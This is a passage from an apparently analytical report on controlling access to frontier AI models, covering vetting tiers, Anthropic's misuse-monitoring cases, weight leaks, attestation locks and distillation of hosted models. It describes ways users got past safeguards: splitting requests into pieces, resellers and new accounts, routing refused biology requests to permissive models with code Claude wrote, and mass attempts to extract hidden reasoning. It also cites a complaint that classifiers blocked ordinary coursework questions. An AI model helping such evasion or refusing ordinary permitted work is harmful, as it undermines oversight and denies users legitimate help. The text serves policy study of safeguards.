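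Such evidence shows that the organisation exists, does the work it claims to do and has a reputation to lose, but it reveals much less about each employee. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it carries out background checks, so Anthropic depends on the employer's honesty and competence.

Applicants also describe what they want the model for, and red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Purpose is the hardest thing to verify because attackers and defenders do much of the same work, such as searching for flaws and writing exploits to see whether the flaws matter. Checking a tester's passport, employer and certificates also wouldn't reveal that they had used the model on a network they have no permission to test.

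Both companies therefore restrict use after approval. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or extending it to outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for work done for clients. By default, it also keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. Organisations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos can take part without data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less evidence if something goes wrong.

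The supplier uses its own judgement to decide whom to approve. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and buying a contract does not guarantee access. In August 2026 OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not change or explain a result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Also in August, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected.

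An approved applicant receives one of three tiers from Anthropic:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at times of high demand |
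| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The supplier runs the classifiers, so it can enforce a tier by technical means, but the customer's administrator chooses the individual users. To make stolen accounts less useful, Anthropic limits how long access keys last and requires stronger login methods for the higher tiers. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key. These measures do not stop a verified user from lending a colleague an open session, or a reseller from selling access to others.

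Renewal is the weakest step, because neither company's rules set an expiry date for approvals. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation, and OpenAI requires a fresh approval for GPT-6 Cyber, but an account that attracts no attention can apparently continue indefinitely. Replacing an access key every seven days confirms that the login is current, but the supplier could still miss a change in the company's ownership or a tester's job. A yearly check of the organisation and its list of users would be a modest improvement.

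### Who received access, and who decided

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened Glasswing to 150 more organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* confirms that this round included organisations overseas. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) puts the recipients at more than 200 companies and governments.

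All partners had broadly the same terms for Mythos Preview. They could use it for defensive work, at first with free credits and then at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They accessed it through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could use the model without receiving its weights.

Getting access could be slow. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic for two months before the June expansion, according to Axios. The suspension followed, and on 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the remaining American and foreign partners.

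Anthropic chose the first partners itself while discussing the model with US officials. By the end of June, the US government was deciding which of them could regain access, and since October it has helped review every new applicant for Specialized Access. The government also asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first. A foreign electricity company that applies to Anthropic for the top tier is therefore, in effect, also applying to the US government.

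### Does vetting leave other defenders exposed?

All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners were American, and most were very large. The later rules admit smaller firms and individuals, but established companies can more easily produce the evidence Anthropic asks for, such as security certificates and accreditations. Location can also count against an applicant. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists among the reasons for refusal the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that somebody could compel access, both of which an applicant such as a hospital can do little about.

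Attackers can use open-weight models without applying for access. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Unverified defenders are even worse off. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

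The suppliers can reply that much of the world runs on the same software. A fix to Linux protects a bank in Lagos as well as one in New York, if both install it. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and gave Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. ITPro reported that more than 30 open-source projects had joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to repair widely used software. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for similar work.

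This works well for shared software, but it doesn't help with a program that a single water company commissioned fifteen years ago, or with equipment that nobody updates. Publishing a repair can even put organisations that are slow to install it at risk, because attackers may study the repair to learn what the flaw was.

Suppliers can also provide a powerful model's results without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, since a malicious user can try to steer the model. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme through which approved partners build the company's cyber models into their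 own security products. A small company abroad could use such a product without passing the checks for direct access.

The product still requires some checks, because an attacker could submit somebody else's code and use the list of flaws it returns. Only those who can pay for it and are willing to show their code to the supplier can use it. Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to extend these services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue.

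Delay is the more serious problem. Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos Preview in April and let individual defenders apply for Mythos-class access six months later, in October. If open models trail the leading closed ones by six to twelve months, a defender who waits that long may get little or none of the head start. Vetting is easier to justify when the supplier uses the early months to repair shared software and admits smaller defenders quickly, and harder when a defender's place in the queue depends on their ability to lobby.

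### When the recipient is a whole country

Anthropic already delegates part of its verification. An approved company can add members of its security team without a new application, and is responsible for ensuring they meet the requirements. Anthropic can accept this partly because it can check the company independently, through public registers and the organisations that issue certificates.

A state issues passports, keeps the business register and may accredit testers, so it could supply genuine documents for intelligence officers it wanted to place in a hospital's security team. It could also order a verified hospital to hand over its access. Anthropic's rules include a route for government red teams, which must name their leader, give their approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. That works for a ministry testing its own network, but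 a security service attacking a foreign network may also be authorised by its own government.

The October rules also called for more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A company can decline such an applicant and sell to others, but an international bargain would have to admit the state and then separate its civilian users from the rest.

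To do that, the recipient would need a national body that registers users, checks their employers and removes them when they leave. Each user would need their own identifier, visible to the supplier even if only the national body held the name, so that reviewers could connect the same person's requests. The supplier, or an international inspector, would have to check samples from the register against actual staff and usage records. Approvals would need expiry dates. Separate limits for each agency would let the supplier suspend one agency without cutting off the country's hospitals.

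These checks could work reasonably well against criminals, but if the supplier fears the government itself, it would be relying on a national register provided by the party it suspects. The supplier could then scan the country's software and return only the repairs. That requires less trust in the country, but the country would have to show a foreign supplier the code that runs its power stations and banks.

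## Misuse monitoring: Anthropic's September 2026 report

A host that has checked who its customers are still has to find out what they do with the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from romance scams to missile design. It includes five cases of biological research that the company thought could support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

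### From an alarm to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, software that can block a dangerous request at once or flag the account for attention. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that does this work, also lists tips from enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources as starting points.

Human investigators then read the activity to understand what the user was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they also identify who is behind the account. This step, called attribution, matters because the same request can mean different things from a hospital and from a weapons laboratory. Anthropic then bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product design. For example, after investigating several weapons projects, it introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.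 It also shares some findings with governments, other companies and the public.

### Why most alarms are false

Software cannot handle misuse monitoring alone, because harmful requests are so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will catch 95 harmful requests and flag about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all.

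The supplier could avoid reading flagged requests by blocking them all, but it would then refuse 50,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. One anonymous complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and Anthropic describes its five biology cases without giving the classifier's error rates.

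Reviewers can do much better by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and all 100 harmful requests come from ten of those accounts. If the supplier investigates only accounts with at least three alarms, it will almost certainly find all ten harmful accounts, plus about 15 innocent ones that reached three by chance. Its staff then review about 25 accounts instead of 50,000 alarms.

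False alarms don't occur at random, contrary to that calculation's assumption. A virologist working on a vaccine will set off a biology classifier repeatedly, while a careful attacker will spread the work over many accounts. To clear the virologist, reviewers need to know where she works and what her laboratory does. They also need a way to tell when several accounts belong to one person, so that they can catch the attacker.

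In one case from the report, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers and write price enquiries. Each request looked mundane, but together they formed part of an effort to get around European trade controls. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller pieces. Linking accounts also brings in a lot of innocent activity. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers designing a swarm of attack drones, but eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

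### What 832 banned accounts taught the investigators

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an earlier Anthropic study, shows how investigations feed back into detection. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the users' activities with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

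The score adds points for how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, but that would give a score of zero to a user who had written working malware and had no known victim. Anthropic wants to catch such a user before there is a victim.

About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between machines inside a network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. The users' technical skill and the number of methods they tried were much less closely related to the score. The link between network movement and high scores may be partly circular, because the scoring seems to give extra weight to activities inside a victim's network. Still, monitors can look for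 this movement, and Anthropic has adjusted its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also selected accounts whose activity they knew enough about to classify, so the study cannot show how common misuse is or how much of it Anthropic missed.

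### Two virus projects

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to study mutations that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and escape the immune system. This work, known as gain-of-function research, can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Although the application described the researchers as civilians, they intended to do the work at a military research institute.

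The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic investigated anyway because the combination of subject and institution was worrying, and found an AI platform that served dozens of life scientists. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned every account it could connect to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI developers.

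Anthropic had not seen everything, partly because the platform used a service that keeps no customer data. The research continued after the investigation, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had gone further than a funding proposal. The classifier had therefore stopped the original application but not all the later help.

In the second case, a researcher was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic discovered the activity in May, after the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Claude helped plan studies, analyse data, interpret results and edit text. The plan was at a very early stage, but it included genetic changes associated with airborne spread in animals, and the researcher's group probably had physical access to samples of the virus.

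The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the conversations took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had put lighter safeguards on its older models because its tests showed that they could not meaningfully help an expert. It estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help, which is plausible for models of this age, though Anthropic is assessing its own product. It cut off the researcher's access and used the case to improve its safeguards.

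### Research that the classifier let through

In the other three cases the classifier allowed most or all of the work. One person at a state-associated laboratory used Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system, so the classifier did not block the work. But the same knowledge would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that ability.

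Another researcher compiled an atlas of substances found in animal venoms and built software to optimise these substances. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered substances that can cause paralysis. In the last case, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identities of some of them.

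Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop expert research on new compounds with possible medical uses. The company banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported countries. A supplier can establish such a breach much more easily than the purpose of an experiment. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both permit the benefits of such expert research and prevent the harm, and that the company should offer advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

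Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it regards as adversarial. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. The company does not say how many were worrying, and the search may have missed others. Still, the result suggests that the five cases were not isolated and that a rule excluding whole countries would mostly exclude scientists doing harmless work.

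### How far to trust the evidence

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It reasonably explains that exposure could put working scientists at risk, but the omission prevents outsiders from checking its account. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had a financial interest in appearing vigilant. But a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out some of the failures.

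Experts disagree about what the cases mean. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many and perhaps all of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news article. Researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature, and may use a harmless stand-in for the virus. In *Anthropic Park*, an essay for the group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson sees no reason to do the chikungunya work today except to threaten or do harm. The bird flu project puzzled him more because other scientists had published similar experiments more than a decade earlier.

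Both men know the field well, yet they drew very different conclusions from the same descriptions. An investigator at an AI company may have the full conversations but will often face the same difficulty. A supplier can learn from monitoring that a military institute wants to make a virus spread more easily, but it probably can't learn the reason.

### Bans, resellers and other models

The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of the ban. Within weeks the operator was using accounts under new identities to develop the platform again, and its customers were still reaching Claude through other companies. When Anthropic published the report in September, it was still banning accounts connected to the platform as it found them.

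Resellers make such returns easier. They obtain access to a model and sell it to people the supplier would not accept, including people in countries it does not serve. They also make account activity harder for reviewers to interpret. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator who assumed the account belonged to one person would have misread its activity. Banning such an account cuts off all its customers, including harmless ones, but each of them can look for another reseller.

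The platform's operator also arranged for biology requests to go to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the task as innocent. For these users, Claude's refusal meant only that they got the next best model willing to answer, though that can still be a real loss if that model is much weaker. Anthropic warned the affected model developers, who can tighten their own safeguards if they host their models.

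A ban can also come after the user has finished the work. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so Anthropic did not disable it by closing the consultant's account. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

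These are serious failures, but Anthropic knows about them only because it hosts the model. If the virologists had been using downloaded weights from the start, the company would have had no blocked grant application to investigate and would not have found the platform.

### What a recipient state would be accepting

An international bargain would remove some of the difficulties by giving the recipient state official accounts. Its scientists would not need a reseller to reach the model. Its government would also have something to lose if the supplier suspended access, whereas the platform operator could open new accounts.

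After admitting a country, however, the supplier could no longer ban users there because of their location, which was its simplest ground for a ban and the one it used in the toxin cases. It would have to object to the research itself. A state could also use its official accounts only for acceptable work and send sensitive work through resellers or local models, so the supplier would still have to look for covert use by that country.

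The recipient's main objection is likely to be that monitoring exposes its secrets, and Anthropic's statements support this. Anthropic writes that AI providers will continue to see threats in real-world use that even governments cannot, and that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value. It also shares such findings with governments. A health ministry that used the model to plan a vaccine might reveal which viruses it holds, which laboratories can handle them and which outbreaks it fears. The ministry might see a 30-day search like Anthropic's as espionage.

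Secrets can also reach a supplier by accident. Anthropic says that Chinese developers, while copying Claude's abilities, relayed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. These included working passwords for a Russian government database and camera footage from a user Anthropic thinks was linked to China's army. The customers had no reason to think an American company would receive them. A recipient with military users would want much stricter protection than an ordinary business contract provides.

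If the supplier agrees to keep no data, a classifier can still block requests as they arrive, but investigators have no stored requests to read if a pattern emerges later. The chikungunya platform made use of this gap, and Anthropic now considers data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology, along with evidence about the user's account and institution.

At present the supplier decides how closely to monitor. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked the five projects voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. A treaty could require monitoring and restrict what the supplier does with the information, for example by forbidding it to pass anything to its own intelligence services except evidence of specified dangers. The recipient would have trouble checking that the supplier complied, so it would probably want some control over the monitoring.

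### Could the two sides monitor together?

One possibility is to run the model and its classifier in the recipient's country, on hardware that neither side can alter alone, and send only the flagged requests abroad. With the earlier illustrative numbers, 99.5% of requests would stay private. But the remaining 50,000 would include much of the country's most sensitive biology, because a biology classifier flags such work. If the recipient could experiment freely with the classifier, it could also learn what the classifier misses.

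The two sides could protect those alarms by sharing the data in stages. At first, the supplier would see only account numbers and the type and number of alarms. If an account passed an agreed threshold, a joint panel would read its requests, and the recipient would reveal the user's name only if the panel found good reason to ask for it. If the panel reviewed the 25 accounts in the example, it would read 250 of the 10 million requests. Many of those would come from the country's vaccine researchers, so panel members would need to understand biology and keep what they read confidential.

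Like a national register of users, a joint panel would work badly when the recipient's own laboratory is the suspect. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that Anthropic suspected a link to a government or military, or deliberate concealment, in all five biology cases. A government with a veto could stop the panel from inspecting such accounts. An international body that could inspect them without consent would solve that problem, but the recipient would have to trust its staff with state secrets, and the supplier would have to trust them to recognise a dangerous experiment.

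Software could take over some of the reading. In principle, secure hardware can run an agreed program on data that neither government can see, then release only the result, such as the number identifying an account that has passed the threshold. This would protect routine traffic, but a person would still have to read a flagged grant application to judge it.

Each of these protections also removes context. Anthropic found the chikungunya platform by connecting accounts, resellers and institutions. A panel that saw only ten requests from a numbered account could hardly have made those connections. Engineers also need real examples of misuse to improve a classifier, and a recipient that insists on secrecy may refuse to release them.

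The parties could reduce the conflict by monitoring more dangerous work more closely. Schools, tax offices and most hospital staff could use a model that refuses advanced biology, with automatic blocking and little or no stored data. Scientists who need help with advanced biology would use separate accounts under their own names, with stored records that the panel could open. A government that did not want its biologists monitored could decline those accounts and still receive the rest.

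## Onward copying: the LLaMA leak and distillation of hosted models

Customer checks and monitoring cover only the copies of a model that the supplier knows about, so they fail if a recipient passes on the weights or trains another model to match its abilities. In 2023, Meta gave the LLaMA weights to approved researchers, and they were public within about a week. In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of its hosted models by collecting many millions of their answers.

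### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. They spread through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders also share pieces of a file with each other, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

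The licence allowed only non-commercial research. It was personal to the researcher and Meta could revoke it, so Meta had grounds to sue a recipient who shared the files, if it could identify them. People who downloaded the files from 4chan had never agreed to the licence. Meta could rely only on copyright against them, and whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, since a computer produces the numbers. Meta sent takedown notices and some download pages disappeared, but the BitTorrent copies stayed available.

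The licence did restrain people with a reputation to protect. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They published their data and code but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. Within days, hobbyists had followed the same method and shared their own versions.

In a similar leak in January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral posted a compressed version of an unpublished model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. A watermark may help a supplier sue or drop a careless customer, but it would do little against a government that meant to share the model. The supplier would know who was responsible but could not get the file back.

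### Holding a licensed copy more tightly

Designs for a technical lock on encrypted weights usually rely on remote attestation, in which a computer proves to a distant party what hardware and software it is using.

The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor. When the recipient's server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, which can include the model's classifiers and logging. It signs this fingerprint together with a random number the supplier has just sent, so the recipient can't reuse an old signature. The supplier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the version both sides approved. It sends the decryption key only if both checks pass, in a form that only the protected part of that machine can read. The server's administrator can query the model but cannot copy its weights by ordinary means.

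The supplier can also make the permission expire. The key might work for 30 days, after which the server deletes it and has to prove its state again. To enforce the time limit, the protected software needs a clock that the recipient can't set back. Alternatively, it can count requests instead of days.

Encryption alone helps only with onward transfer, because a stolen disk is useless without the key. Attestation can also restore use restrictions, since a recipient that switches off the approved classifiers loses the key at the next check. The same software can support customer verification and monitoring by requiring each user to log in and keeping a log that the recipient cannot edit. However, the supplier sees that log only if the recipient shares it.

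Expiry restores the supplier's power to withdraw the model, because the supplier can decline to renew permission. It also helps with repair, because the supplier can refuse renewal to a server that runs an old version. Both work only when the current permission runs out, so with a 30-day permission a faulty safeguard could stay in use for a month. But with a one-day permission, a recipient's hospitals could lose the model whenever the connection failed.

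All these protections are weaker when the recipient owns the building where the hardware is kept, because people with unlimited time alone with the hardware may eventually get past them.

### Closed models on customers' premises

Some suppliers already install closed models in their customers' buildings. In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available through Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in a customer's data centre with no connection to the internet or to Google. Google named several Singaporean government agencies among the early customers. Google and Nvidia say that security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips protect the customer's data from outsiders and the model from unauthorised access. This may be the closest thing to effective technical protection for a frontier model, but the claim comes from the two companies that sell the technology.

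A disconnected site also gives up some of the control that the lock could restore, because Google can't monitor requests there and the customer must agree to load any repair.

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Mistral did not publish the weights of Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, but a customer can run the model on four of its own processors. Both suppliers had reason to trust the recipients, because OpenAI was dealing with its own government and a company that licenses a model from Mistral has assets and a contract to lose. Protections on the weights would face a much harder test if the recipient were a state that wanted to break them.

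### How answers become training data

To distil a hosted model, the teacher, a developer collects questions, such as programming tasks, and sends them to it. The developer keeps the good answers, for instance code that passes its tests, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the questions and those answers. Each training step adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's answer becomes slightly more probable. After enough examples, the student also answers new questions in a similar way to the teacher.

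Distillation doesn't always take much data. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated for less than $500. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

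Copiers particularly want the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its answer, because it shows the student how to reach that answer. Suppliers therefore hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic describes a developer that tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

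### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In September, Anthropic published much larger figures, which cover different lengths of time. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days each covers.

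| Developer | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

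Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place after 1 May, the later total would still include more than 120 million others. Either the campaign grew after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

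According to Anthropic, the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The operators collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to help train three generations of Qwen. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

Other developers allegedly obtained Claude's answers to questions that other people had asked. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Banning a developer's accounts doesn't stop this trade, because other people asked the questions, possibly for ordinary reasons.

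US security agencies support the general accusation. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning naming Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

### What the accused companies and their government reply

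Most of the companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request made outside business hours. Their silence isn't an admission, and a company that faces possible US sanctions may have other reasons not to comment.

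The Chinese government has been more direct. Its Commerce Ministry said the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures. The Associated Press reported in *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* that the Foreign Ministry called the American claims unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, said that distillation is a standard industry technique and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly.

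The dispute over Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, is more specific. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Moonshot denied the claim about K3. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations. In September Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed requests mostly to Opus models. This supports a charge of distillation but does little to confirm that Moonshot targeted Fable.

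Anthropic also has its own interests. Its June letter asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers and restrict their access to chips. Outsiders can't check how it linked particular accounts to particular companies. But the practice itself is not in doubt. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found Chinese companies and universities openly describing how they trained models on answers from American models. Those documents don't establish the scale of the covert campaigns or who ran the false accounts.

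The supplier's legal position resembles Meta's after the LLaMA leak. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, and Anthropic distils its own models. Anthropic complains that the copiers broke its terms of service and used fraudulent accounts. Those terms bind a customer who accepts them, but are hard to enforce against a foreign company that used a false name or bought transcripts from someone else. In June, US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary has since threatened sanctions in cases that amount to theft of intellectual property.

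### How much ability is transferred

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a student model learned. A developer may discard most of the answers, or use many of them to grade and clean other data, as Anthropic says Z.AI did.

Published experiments have had mixed results. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had copied its confident style but improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

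Reasoning seems to transfer much better. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples drawn from about 800,000 that it had prepared with its own R1 model. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's examples, it scored 47.0%. DeepSeek owned R1 and had its full reasoning, which a company copying a closed model would first have to extract. Developers can also check mathematical answers automatically, so the result may not carry over to medicine or law.

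People close to the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

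Better defences may now provide a rough test of how much distillation helps. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, requires suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and tries to trace reseller accounts to the organisation behind them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, cites an unnamed source as saying that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5. If so, answers from American models had helped Z.AI considerably. But this is one anonymous account, and new US restrictions on computing power threaten a further delay. Z.AI also released another model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

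Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A supplier's defences are therefore less effective if a competitor with a similar model has weaker ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, although Anthropic says antitrust rules make this harder. A developer can distil an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can detect it.

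### Why refusals need not come with the abilities

Copying a model's abilities doesn't automatically copy its safeguards. A developer that wants a capable student model will usually discard refusals from the training data, because refusing a programming task doesn't teach programming. The student is then trained on few refusals, and it learns nothing from the classifiers around the hosted model.

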